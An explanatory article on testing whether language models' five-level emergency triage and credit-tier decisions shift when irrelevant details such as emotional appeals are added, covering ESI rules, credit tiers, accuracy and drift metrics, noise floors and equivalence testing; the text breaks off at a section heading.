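# How irrelevant information affects language models' triage and credit-tier decisions

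## What are five-level triage and credit-tier decisions, and what counts as irrelevant information?

Emergency triage and credit grading both sort people into ordered levels. A triage nurse rates how urgently a patient needs care, usually on a five-level scale. A lender estimates how likely a borrower is to miss payments and assigns a risk grade, or tier. Researchers are testing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on both tasks. They want to know how often a model picks the right level and whether its choice changes when the case description includes details that should not affect it, such as a relative's opinion or an applicant's race.

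The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the triage scale that most US hospitals use, includes the case of a 34-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation. Her heart rate is 102 beats a minute, just over the adult limit of 100, and her other vital signs are normal. The handbook rates her as level 3. Suppose the notes also mentioned that her brother, who drove her in, thinks it is nothing serious.

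Or take a loan applicant with a credit score of 672, a verified income, and debt payments that take up 38.5% of that income. These figures come from a mortgage case in *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), written to test whether emotional stories sway language models. Suppose the applicant ends the application by pleading that the past few months have been desperate and that the loan means everything to the family.

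Under ordinary rules, neither the triage level nor the credit tier should change. But small changes to the added sentence would make it relevant. If the brother reports that his sister has been confused since this morning, she belongs in level 2. If the applicant writes that he lost his job last week, the income figure is out of date. Whether added information is evidence or a distractor (information that should not change the decision) therefore depends on which facts the rules use.

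### The Emergency Severity Index

The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, in 1998, and 94% of US emergency departments now use it. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. Unlike some other national scales, the ESI does not set a maximum waiting time for each level. A nurse works through four questions in a fixed order and can stop early for the sickest patients.

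The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, defibrillation or a large transfusion. If so, the patient is level 1. Diagnostic tests do not count as lifesaving interventions, however urgent, so needing a brain scan for a suspected stroke does not by itself make a patient level 1.

If the answer is no, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. The nurse assigns level 2 if the patient has a condition that could quickly get worse (chest pain that may be a heart attack, a fever during chemotherapy), new confusion or lethargy, or severe pain or distress.

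Patients who pass both questions are probably stable, and the nurse sorts them by how many kinds of hospital resource they will need before someone can decide whether to admit, transfer or discharge them. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and tetanus shots don't count as resources.

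The nurse checks vital signs last. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should lead the nurse to consider moving a level 3 patient up to level 2.

Parts of this are plain rules. The resource count converts into a level by simple arithmetic, and a baby under four weeks old with a temperature above 38°C is always at least level 2. Most of the rest needs judgement. Counting resources means forecasting what a doctor will order, which depends on local practice. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat, for example, is level 4 where the department routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 where it does not. The vital-sign limits are exact numbers, but crossing one only prompts a review of the level, and the woman with a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3. In another worked case, a 72-year-old with lung disease and an infected cat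 bite has an oxygen reading of 91%, which is normal for her. The Emergency Nurses Association still moves her up to level 2, because the infection could explain her fast pulse and breathing and her steroid medicine may be hiding how ill she is.

The high-risk question is the least precise of the four. A pain score of 7 out of 10 or more requires the nurse to consider level 2, but not to assign it. Someone with a limb injury and pain of 10 can often wait with ice and painkillers, while someone with a kidney stone should not wait. In studies the handbook cites, nurses were right about 43% of the time at this step and 59% of the time in assigning ESI levels overall. These figures matter for any test of a model because the "correct" level in a hospital record is usually one nurse's judgement.

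ESI levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. The handbook therefore warns against averaging them. A department with one level 1 patient and one level 5 patient has the same average as a department with two level 3 patients, but not the same workload.

### Credit tiers

Lenders set credit tiers mainly by credit score, a number that summarizes a person's borrowing record. They commonly also consider the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments) and recent payment history, although missed payments already lower the score.

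There is no standard set of credit tiers. *Borrower risk profiles* (2026), a data series from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has five: deep subprime (below 580), subprime (580–619), near-prime (620–659), prime (660–719) and super-prime (720 and above). The CFPB's study of car loans, *Examining potential impact of high vehicle costs on Americans*, uses four tiers with different cutoffs, and its "prime" tier starts at 680. An applicant with a score of 672 is prime on the first scale but "nonprime" on the second.

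A tier can settle whether a lender approves an application, and at what price. PaymentsJournal's *How Does Credit Risk Affect Loan Approval and Pricing* gives CFPB figures for credit cards in five risk categories:

| Risk category | Approval rate | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subprime and worse | 13% | 36% |
| Near-prime | 31% | 24% |
| Prime | 57% | 22% |
| Prime plus | 75% | 17% |
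| Superprime | 84% | 11% |

The steps between tiers are uneven, as expected of an ordinal scale. Moving from near-prime to prime raises the chance of approval by 26 percentage points but lowers the interest rate by only 2. Moving from the bottom category to near-prime raises the chance of approval by 18 points and lowers the rate by 12. The effect of a one-tier error therefore depends on which two tiers are confused.

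Mortgage lending uses the same approach with larger grids. Fannie Mae, a large buyer of US mortgages, publishes an *Eligibility Matrix* (2026) that limits which loans it will accept, using credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan size relative to the home's value. Its *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) then changes the price according to the credit score and features such as the loan's purpose and whether the owner will live in the home.

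The much smaller scheme below, invented for illustration, shows how a tier rule works. The lender starts at tier 1 and stops at the first row where the applicant meets every condition.

| Tier (invented) | Credit score | Debt-to-income ratio | Late payments in past two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 740 or more | 30% or less | None |
| 2 | 700 or more | 36% or less | At most 1 |
| 3 | 660 or more | 40% or less | At most 2 |
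| 4 | 620 or more | 45% or less | At most 3 |
| 5 (highest risk) | Anyone else | | |

With one late payment, the applicant from the opening is in tier 3. This task is well specified, meaning that the stated rules (the table) and facts (the three numbers) determine one correct level. It still has boundary cases. A ratio of 40% puts the applicant in tier 3, and a ratio of 41% puts them in tier 4. The rule is clear for both, but a model that slightly misreads or misapplies a number will go wrong first in cases like these.

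Full ESI triage requires judgement, so experienced nurses can read the same notes and disagree. Chun and Elkins made a well-specified, two-way version by removing the judgement. Their rules give priority to a patient whose oxygen saturation is below 92%, whose heart rate is above 120 or below 50, or whose record shows unresponsiveness or new confusion. All other patients wait. These rules make it easy to prove that an added sentence is irrelevant, but they leave out the steps at which a nurse is most likely to be swayed, such as forecasting resources and deciding whether pain is severe. A good result on this task therefore can't be assumed to carry over to the full scale.

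### Four kinds of added text

The simplest kind of irrelevant information is unrelated filler, such as the weather or a baseball score. Researchers use it mainly as a control, since a longer prompt might change the answer regardless of what the extra words mean. Chun and Elkins kept their neutral passages within 10% of the length of the emotional ones. Truly neutral filler is hard to write, however. In one of their neutral passages, they ask the official to judge the request strictly by the applicable rules, which could itself influence the decision.

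Emotional appeals describe suffering or beg for an exception. In a typical one from the same study, the writer is "desperate and ashamed", cannot get out of bed on some days, and asks for compassion. Such an appeal seems more relevant than the weather because it concerns the person in the case, and human officials may well be swayed by it.

Other people's opinions about the case are a different sort of pressure because they suggest an answer. Examples are the brother who thinks it is nothing serious and the colleague who presses a triage nurse to pick a lower level because the department is full. The Emergency Nurses Association calls the latter practice dangerous and "not uncommon". The nurse should set the level by the patient's current risk, however crowded the waiting room is. Opinions are tricky because they often come mixed with observations. A mother who says her child is not himself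 may be reporting a change in mental state, which in a child calls for immediate attention.

Social details such as race, sex, age, housing, insurance and neighbourhood are the hardest to classify because many of them correlate with risk. The handbook gives a US maternal death rate of 23.8 per 100,000 live births overall and 55.3 among Black women, yet none of the four ESI questions is about race. It also cites a study of veterans' hospitals in which Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients did, so race can mislead in practice. Age and sex can be clinical evidence, however, and deleting every social detail from a hospital's notes would remove that evidence along with the distractors. Women having a heart attack may arrive with tiredness or nausea instead of the classic chest pain, and an injured patient over 55 can have dangerously poor circulation despite normal vital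 signs.

### Relevance depends on the rule

Whether information counts as irrelevant depends on the decision rule. In Chun and Elkins's triage task, a patient's description of distress is inadmissible unless an objective finding supports it. Under the ESI, severe psychological distress can itself qualify a patient for level 2, and an acute grief reaction is a listed example. A model that assigns a more urgent level to a patient who is sobbing and newly bereaved therefore follows the ESI but breaks the rule in Chun and Elkins's task.

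Similarly, the fact that a patient arrived by ambulance adds little by itself. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses not to let the method of arrival keep them from assigning the right level, since a relative may drop a dying patient at the front door. But if an ambulance crew had to cut the patient out of a car with mechanical tools, that detail about the crash warrants level 2.

Hardship stories can also contain evidence about credit. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* that adding loan officers' written assessments to the usual numerical data improved predictions of default on 2,460 small-business loans from a Chinese bank. Only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, which is a small sample, but earlier studies reviewed in the paper found similar results with borrowers' own short descriptions of their loans. The hardship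 story is still irrelevant under the invented table above, because "irrelevant" here means that the lender's rule doesn't use the information, whether or not it helps predict default.

US law forbids lenders from treating an applicant worse because of race, religion or sex, even if that information would improve a forecast. A test of a credit model therefore has to count these details as distractors.

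### Asking a model for a level

To get a triage level or credit tier from a language model, a researcher writes a prompt containing the instructions and the case. The template by Chun and Elkins is typical of rule-bound tests. It assigns the model a role, such as loan underwriter, lists the rules and allowed answers, and contains an instruction to consider only admissible facts. The reply must follow a fixed, machine-readable format that puts the decision first, followed by the supporting rules, a confidence figure and a brief explanation. Because a model writes its reply in order, this format makes it commit to a decision before it writes its reasons, unless it has already reasoned at length before replying.

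Other designs leave the model to sort the admissible facts from the rest. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models for an ESI level based on either a finished patient record or increasingly long portions of a nurse-patient conversation.

The same prompt can produce different levels on different runs, because a model does not store one answer. It computes a score for every possible next piece of text and turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, its probability is

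$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the user chooses. As $T$ approaches zero, the top-scoring option takes all the probability, and the model always picks it; engineers call this greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the program draws an option at random according to the probabilities.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives level 3 a probability of 60% and level 2 a probability of 40%. At 0.7, a common setting, those probabilities become about 64% and 36%, and two runs of the same prompt will disagree about 46% of the time. If level 3 instead has a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, two runs at 0.7 will disagree less than once in 300 pairs. Random variation is therefore concentrated in cases where the probability is split between levels, which are often boundary cases.

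To handle this, Srirag and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results and also tried taking the majority of five random runs. Voting only partly helps, because in the 64-to-36 example level 2 would still win about a quarter of the five-run votes. Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either, because small rounding differences on the provider's computers can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

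Repeating a run also leaves some faults hidden. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs of emergency patients and pairs of households in need of housing, then built rankings from the answers. They distinguish between whether the judgements within one run fit together and whether separate runs agree, and a model can do well on either and badly on the other. They point out that neither check can detect bias that is perfectly consistent. Finding that kind of bias takes two prompts that differ only in the suspect detail, each repeated enough times to distinguish the detail's effect from the variation between runs of the same prompt.

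## How are accuracy and drift measured on a five-level scale?

Accuracy measures compare the model's levels with reference levels, usually from a hospital record or an answer key. Drift measures compare the model's levels for the same case with and without a distractor, so they need no reference level. This helps in triage, where experts may disagree about a patient's level but still agree that her brother's opinion should not change it.

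### Accuracy

Suppose models A and B each assign ESI levels to the same 100 patients, 20 at each reference level. Each model's results form a confusion matrix, with a row for each reference level and a column for each assigned level. Correct answers lie on the diagonal.

| Model A: reference level | Assigned 1 | Assigned 2 | Assigned 3 | Assigned 4 | Assigned 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
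| 2 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

| Model B: reference level | Assigned 1 | Assigned 2 | Assigned 3 | Assigned 4 | Assigned 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Both models assign the correct level to 80 of 100 patients. Model A misses the other 20 by one level, and model B misses them by three. Five of the patients model B gets wrong need an immediate lifesaving intervention but would wait at level 4, alongside people who need a single X-ray.

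| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Within-one-level accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.2 levels | 0.6 levels |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Under-triage rate | 10% | 10% |
| Over-triage rate | 10% | 10% |

Exact accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference level, ignores the size of the errors. Within-one-level accuracy also accepts answers that are one level off. It separates the two models here, but it is very lenient on a five-level scale. If a department's 100 patients were split 2, 20, 50, 23 and 5 across levels 1 to 5, a program that always answered "level 3" would have an exact accuracy of 50% and a within-one-level accuracy of 93%. Real records can be almost as lopsided. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built triage conversations from emergency department records in which always choosing the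 most common level would be right 42% of the time.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of levels by which the model misses:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert \hat{y}_i-y_i\rvert$$

where $y_i$ is the reference level of patient $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the level the model assigned. One three-level miss adds as much as three one-level misses, which few clinicians would accept. MAE also treats the steps between levels as equal. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) faults it on this ground, since the score depends on the numbers attached to the levels and not only on their order.

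Common levels dominate the MAE as well. The always-level-3 program has an MAE of 0.57 in the imaginary department, because half the patients there really are level 3. One remedy is to calculate the MAE separately for each reference level and average the five results:

$$\text{MAE}^{M}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\lvert \hat{y}_i-k\rvert$$

with $n_k$ the number of patients at level $k$. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019), a competition that included sorting tweets into five grades from highly negative to highly positive, used this class-averaged version as its main measure for that task. It raises the always-level-3 program's error to 1.2 levels. The drawback is that rare levels make the score jumpy. With only two level 1 patients in the department, misplacing one of them by one level adds 0.1 to the score, as much as misplacing 25 level 3 patients.

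### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers often summarize ordinal accuracy with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the model's errors with those expected by chance and penalizes each error by the square of its distance:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(5-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of patients with reference level $i$ and assigned level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the model's assigned levels were shuffled at random among the patients. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of patients. The weight is 0 for a correct answer, 1/16 for a one-level miss, 9/16 for a three-level miss and 1 for a four-level miss.

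Model A's 20 errors add up to 20 × 1/16 = 1.25, against 22.5 expected by chance, so its QWK is 1 − 1.25/22.5 = 0.94. Model B's errors add up to 20 × 9/16 = 11.25, against 25 expected by chance, so its QWK is 0.55. A perfect model scores 1. The always-level-3 program scores exactly 0, and the main reason to use a kappa is to detect accuracy that comes from giving the same answer every time.

The chance term makes QWK depend on the mix of patients as well as the model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at every level and otherwise misses by one level, equally often up and down where both are possible. With 20 patients at each level, its QWK is 0.95. With 80 patients at level 3 and 10 each at levels 2 and 4, its QWK falls to 0.67, although its exact accuracy and MAE are the same. Random answers drawn from this narrower range would seldom be far wrong, so the same errors lower QWK more.

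Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, found that in automated essay marking, concentrating the cases in one grade can raise or lower kappa, depending on the grade. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* reports a kappa of 1.00 for two triage systems in Poland, but warns that only two of the colour categories occurred there, which can inflate the figure. Srirag and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a sample with roughly equal numbers at each ESI level, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with a score from an ordinary day's arrivals.

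Squaring the distance also means that QWK penalizes small errors only lightly. If 100 patients are spread evenly across the five levels and a rater misplaces half of them by one level, the QWK is still 0.86. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objected to a similar result from a Saudi study of the five-level Canadian triage scale, in which weighted kappa was 0.871 although raw agreement at each level was only 52% to 61%.

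Bergs, Verelst and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital*, trained nurses on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), had them rate written cases, and scored the same ratings in several ways. The nurses matched the reference level 77.5% of the time. Kappa was 0.72 unweighted, 0.84 when disagreements were weighted by the distance between levels, and 0.92 when they were weighted by the square of that distance. Yet the nurses misjudged 37.8% of the level 2 cases, and in 99.2% of those errors they underestimated the urgency.

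van der Wulp, in *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems* (2010), had already concluded that the usual weights reward mistriage too generously, and devised a triage-weighted kappa with harsher penalties. On the Belgian ratings it comes to 0.79.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Another limitation of QWK for triage is that it penalizes rating a level 2 patient as level 4 the same as rating a level 4 patient as level 2. Some researchers change the weights. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital*, for example, gives the largest penalty to disagreements at the most urgent levels. A simpler option is to report under-triage and over-triage separately. ESI numbers rise as urgency falls, so under-triage means $\hat{y}_i>y_i$ and over-triage means $\hat{y}_i<y_i$.

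These rates leave out distance, and models A and B have identical ones. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by counting under-triage of at least $r$ levels:

$$U^{(r)}=\Pr(\hat{y}-y\ge r)$$

$U^{(1)}$ is 10% for both models, but $U^{(3)}$ is 0 for model A and 10% for model B. When Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to 11 language models, the ranking changed with $r$ and differed between QWK and plain under-triage. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest QWK, 0.517, but under-triaged 41% of patients. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, under-triaged only 34% but had a lower QWK, 0.298.

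A model that puts everyone in level 1 never under-triages anyone, so the under-triage rate has to be reported with the over-triage rate. Both rates depend on the mix of patients, since a level 5 patient cannot be under-triaged and a level 1 patient cannot be over-triaged. Reporting them separately for patients at each level removes most of that dependence.

A model's safety score also depends on which answers count as safe. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on records from Nigerian clinics. The models chose among treating the patient at the clinic, referring them that day and referring them immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, referred all 100 emergency patients, so it scored 100% on a lenient measure that accepted either kind of referral, but it referred only 23 of them immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi also assign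 a penalty to each cell of the confusion matrix, which requires deciding how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral.

The same calculations apply to credit tiers, but the errors have different consequences. A tier that is too favourable exposes the lender to losses, while one that is too harsh means the applicant pays more or is denied the loan.

### Drift

When a decision has only two outcomes, a single number can measure drift. Chun and Elkins subtract the approval rate under neutral text from the rate under emotional text. This difference describes the whole change in rates, because if approvals rise from 50% to 53%, refusals must fall by the same three points.

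The shares of cases at the five levels add up to 100%, so describing a change in them takes four numbers. Suppose an emotional passage moves 5 of 100 patients from level 3 to level 2 and another 5 from level 3 to level 4. The share of patients at level 2 or more urgent rises by 5 percentage points, the share at level 3 or more urgent falls by 5 points, and the average level stays the same. Any of these three measures could be used as the five-level version of an approval-rate difference, so drift reported as a single percentage on a five-level task needs its own definition.

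Let $a_i$ be the level that the model gives case $i$ with neutral text and $b_i$ the level with the distractor. Let $F_a(k)$ and $F_b(k)$ be the shares of cases at level $k$ or more urgent under each version. The common summaries are then:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Signed mean shift (net drift) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b_i-a_i)$ |
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[b_i\neq a_i]$ |
| Mean absolute shift | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert b_i-a_i\rvert$ |
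| Earth mover's distance | $\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lvert F_b(k)-F_a(k)\rvert$ |

All four are summaries of the 5 by 5 transition matrix, which counts how many cases went from each level to each other level. It looks like a confusion matrix, but its rows are the model's own answers under neutral text. Here is one for 100 paired cases in which the distractor comes with 6 moves to a more urgent level and 6 moves to a less urgent one:

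| Level with neutral text | 1 with distractor | 2 with distractor | 3 with distractor | 4 with distractor | 5 with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The net drift is (6 − 6)/100 = 0. The flip rate is 12%, and the mean absolute shift is 0.12 levels because every move covers one level. A hospital that looked only at net drift would not see that 6 patients had dropped out of the high-risk level.

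The earth mover's distance treats the five shares as piles of earth in a row and measures the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one row into the other. In this matrix it is 0, because there are 25 patients at level 2 and 40 at level 3 both before and after. If the 12 patients had all started at level 3, with 6 moving to level 2 and 6 to level 4, the distance would be 0.12 and the net drift would still be 0. The earth mover's distance therefore detects some changes that cancel out in the average, but not patients who trade places. It is never larger than the mean absolute shift or smaller than the size of the net drift. Because it doesn't need paired decisions, a hospital can use it to compare, for example, the levels assigned in two different months.

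Opposite errors also cancel in real results. Llama 3.3 70B, another model Gabriel and Olawuyi tested, misjudged 55 of the 60 patients who needed same-day referral, rating 34 too urgent and 21 not urgent enough. Its score on the study's signed measure of direction, which runs from −1 to +1, was only +0.22.

### The noise floor

A 12% flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. To find this noise floor, a researcher runs the neutral version of each case twice and counts the disagreements. If a distractor has no effect, a neutral run and a distractor run should disagree about as often as two neutral runs.

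Suppose the floor is 5%. About 5 of the 100 cases would then flip even without the distractor, and 12 or more would flip by chance in only about 4 tests out of 1,000. The distractor is therefore probably changing some decisions, even though the net drift is 0. Subtracting the floor from the raw 12% leaves 7 percentage points, which is a better estimate of the distractor's effect.

But the floor is an estimate. If the 5% comes from 5 flips in 100 repeated cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and an 11% floor would account for nearly all of the flips. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which compares ways of choosing among models, relies on a floor of 5.37% taken from two runs. One of its findings, a margin of 5.78%, would no longer count as real if the floor were half a point higher.

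A floor measured on one model also can't be used for another. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had four models judge other models' answers in ten repeated runs, with the version fixed and the temperature at 0. Verdicts flipped at rates ranging from 0.13% for Anthropic's Haiku to 5–10% for its Sonnet 4.5. Besides rounding differences, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives two reasons why answers vary at temperature 0: cloud services send requests to different kinds of hardware, and one changed word early in a long reply can alter everything after it.

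In *Instability Floors* (2026), an analysis of fairness tests on clinical AI systems, taking a majority vote over five runs cut the main model's instability floor by 39%, to 5.3%. Each vote used a separate set of runs, so shared answers did not inflate the agreement between votes.

Rerunning a prompt also misses a larger source of variation, which is wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two in models that call software tools. For one small Llama model, rewording the request without changing its meaning caused about 58 times as much variation as repeating it. Adding any sentence, even a neutral one, changes the wording, so a distractor test should include several neutral passages to measure how often swapping one for another changes the level. If those swaps change the level in 11% of cases, a 12% rate for an emotional appeal is almost no evidence that the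 emotional content had an effect.

### Testing for a shift in one direction

When each case appears in two versions, only the cases whose level changed give information about direction. The sign test, the simplest test for ordered data, counts the moves in each direction and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both directions were equally probable. For a split of 10 and 2, that probability is about 4% (p = 0.04). McNemar's test, which Gabriel and Olawuyi used to compare the accuracy of their models, applies the same logic to right and wrong answers.

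The sign test ignores how far each patient moved. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks moves by size, so larger moves count more, but it treats a move from level 1 to 2 as equal to one from 4 to 5. Neither test detects a distractor that pulls patients toward the middle, for example by moving 6 from level 2 to 3 and 6 from level 4 to 3. The Stuart-Maxwell test does, with a p-value of about 0.002 in this example, because it compares the shares of patients at all five levels at once. None of the three can detect the movement in the transition matrix above, where equal numbers of patients swapped levels, so detecting it requires a comparison with the noise floor.

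A cumulative-odds model can use every run of every case and doesn't assume that the levels are equally spaced. It treats a five-level answer as four yes-or-no questions: is the patient at level 1, at level 2 or above, at level 3 or above, at level 4 or above? For run $t$ of case $i$,

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{it}\le k)}{P(Y_{it}>k)}=\theta_k+\beta x_{it}+u_i,\qquad k=1,2,3,4$$

where $x_{it}$ is 1 if the prompt contains the distractor and 0 if not. The four values $\theta_k$ set the starting odds for the four questions, $u_i$ allows for some cases being more urgent than others, and $\beta$ is the effect of the distractor. A positive $\beta$ means more urgent levels.

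If $\beta$ is 0.4, the distractor multiplies the odds by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. This would raise a patient's chance of being placed at level 2 or above from 20% to 27%, or from 50% to 60%. The same distractor moves boundary cases by more percentage points than clear ones, which fits the way a model computes its probabilities.

Assuming that $\beta$ is the same for all four questions and for every case is a weakness. A pull toward the middle violates this assumption because patients become less likely to reach level 2 and more likely to reach level 3, and the fitted $\beta$ may be near 0. An analyst can let $\beta$ differ between questions or cases, but estimating the extra quantities takes more data.

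### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running one case 50 times shows very precisely how a model treats that case but little about how it treats other patients. If an analyst counts the 50 runs as 50 independent observations, the margin of error will be far too small.

*GYROval* (2026) quotes the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho(m-1)$$

with $m$ the number of runs per case and $\rho$ the correlation between results from the same case. Suppose a tester runs 20 cases 50 times each, for 1,000 pairs of answers, and finds that a case that shifts once nearly always shifts again, so that $\rho$ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 49 = 40.2, and the 1,000 pairs are worth about 25 independent ones. At a temperature of 0, where $\rho$ is often close to 1, extra runs add almost nothing. This limits any test with few distinct cases, including Chun and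 Elkins's five-level one, with 360 runs of two scenarios.

There are two usual ways to account for agreement between runs of the same case. One is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language model tests. The more a case's runs agree, the fewer observations they count as, from many when the runs are unrelated to one when they always agree.

The alternative is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst randomly draws as many cases as the test set contains, with replacement. Each drawn case includes all its runs, in both versions. The analyst calculates the drift or flip rate for this new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several cases are variations on one patient, the analyst draws patients instead of cases.

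How much this matters depends on the test. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six, and resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the ranking of the models. With few groups, the correction becomes unreliable. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

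*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is at the low end, with 20 items and 84 replies to each. One of its effects has a p-value of 0.025 by the ordinary method and 0.18 by the cluster bootstrap. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resampled sets, and the paper attributes the higher p-value to a few sets in which the rare behaviour almost disappeared. It keeps 0.025 as its main result. A reader could reasonably accept either p-value, and only more items would settle the question.

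### Showing that an effect is small

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to find one. If none of 20 independent cases flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would show no flips in 20 cases about one time in 20. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 cases with no flips.

To argue that a distractor makes no practical difference, a tester has to set an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then rule out anything bigger. For net drift, the usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one to rule out drift above the margin and one to rule out drift below minus the margin. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies wholly inside the margins.

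Chun and Elkins set a margin of ±3 percentage points for drift in their approve-or-deny decisions. Average drift across six models was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to +2.1, which is within that margin. Each model's own interval extends beyond it, such as the one for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which runs from −5.5 to +2.8. Chun and Elkins count any interval that overlaps the ±3-point range as evidence that the effect is practically zero, but a very imprecise study would pass that test easily because its intervals are so wide. The data support equivalence for the six-model average but leave it unresolved for each individual model.

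A model can also pass an equivalence test on net drift even if its flip rate is above the noise floor. In the example with 6 moves each way, the 90% interval for net drift extends about 0.06 levels on either side of 0, so the model would pass with a margin of 0.1 levels. But its flip rate was 7 points above the noise floor, and if the floor was estimated from another 100 pairs, the true excess could be as high as about 13 points. The flip rate therefore needs its own margin, and the tester has to show that the upper end of the interval for the excess is below that margin.

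Statistics cannot determine how much drift is tolerable, so a hospital has to set that margin itself. In a department with 50,000 visits a year, a distractor that appeared in every record and moved 1% of patients to a less urgent level would affect 500 people. Whether that is tolerable depends on which levels they leave. A hospital might allow one or two percentage points of movement between levels 4 and 5, and far less out of level 2. It has to choose these limits before seeing the results, because almost any drift can look negligible to someone who picks the margin afterwards.

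## What happened when emotional stories were added to rule-bound cases?

In early 2026, Chun and Elkins added emotional stories to cases with fixed rules and found that, on average, language models made almost the same decisions as before. They released two versions of the study. The first covers six models, mainly at temperature 0, and includes a small experiment with five-level triage and loan tiers. The later version covers eight models at temperature 0.7 and has many more experiments, but only on decisions with two outcomes.

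### Fixed facts and changing stories

The main experiments in both versions use the same nine cases, three each on loans, emergency triage and university grade appeals. In each case, the stated rules and facts lead to one correct answer.

Chun and Elkins describe three versions of a mortgage application to a lender that requires a credit score of at least 680. In the first two, the applicant's score is 672. The first includes a vivid story of insecure housing and personal danger, and the second replaces it with neutral text of nearly the same length, for example about a botanical garden. The model should refuse both applications because the score is too low and neither passage changes it. In the third version, the evidence control, the score is 700 and the model should approve. Without this control, a model that refused every applicant would seem unaffected by stories.

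The triage cases work the same way. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 89% goes first because that is below the 92% limit, while a patient with a saturation of 98% and a heart rate of 75 waits, however much distress the story describes.

The stories come in three levels of intensity and two styles, polished and terse. At the highest level, the polished stories contain pleas for compassion in full sentences, while the terse ones begin "Please help. Very bad time." Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

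The prompts also helped the models a lot. They included an instruction to ignore inadmissible information and put the story in a labelled block after the facts. In the later version, the reply format had a field for listing the information the model had ignored.

### The five-level test in the first version

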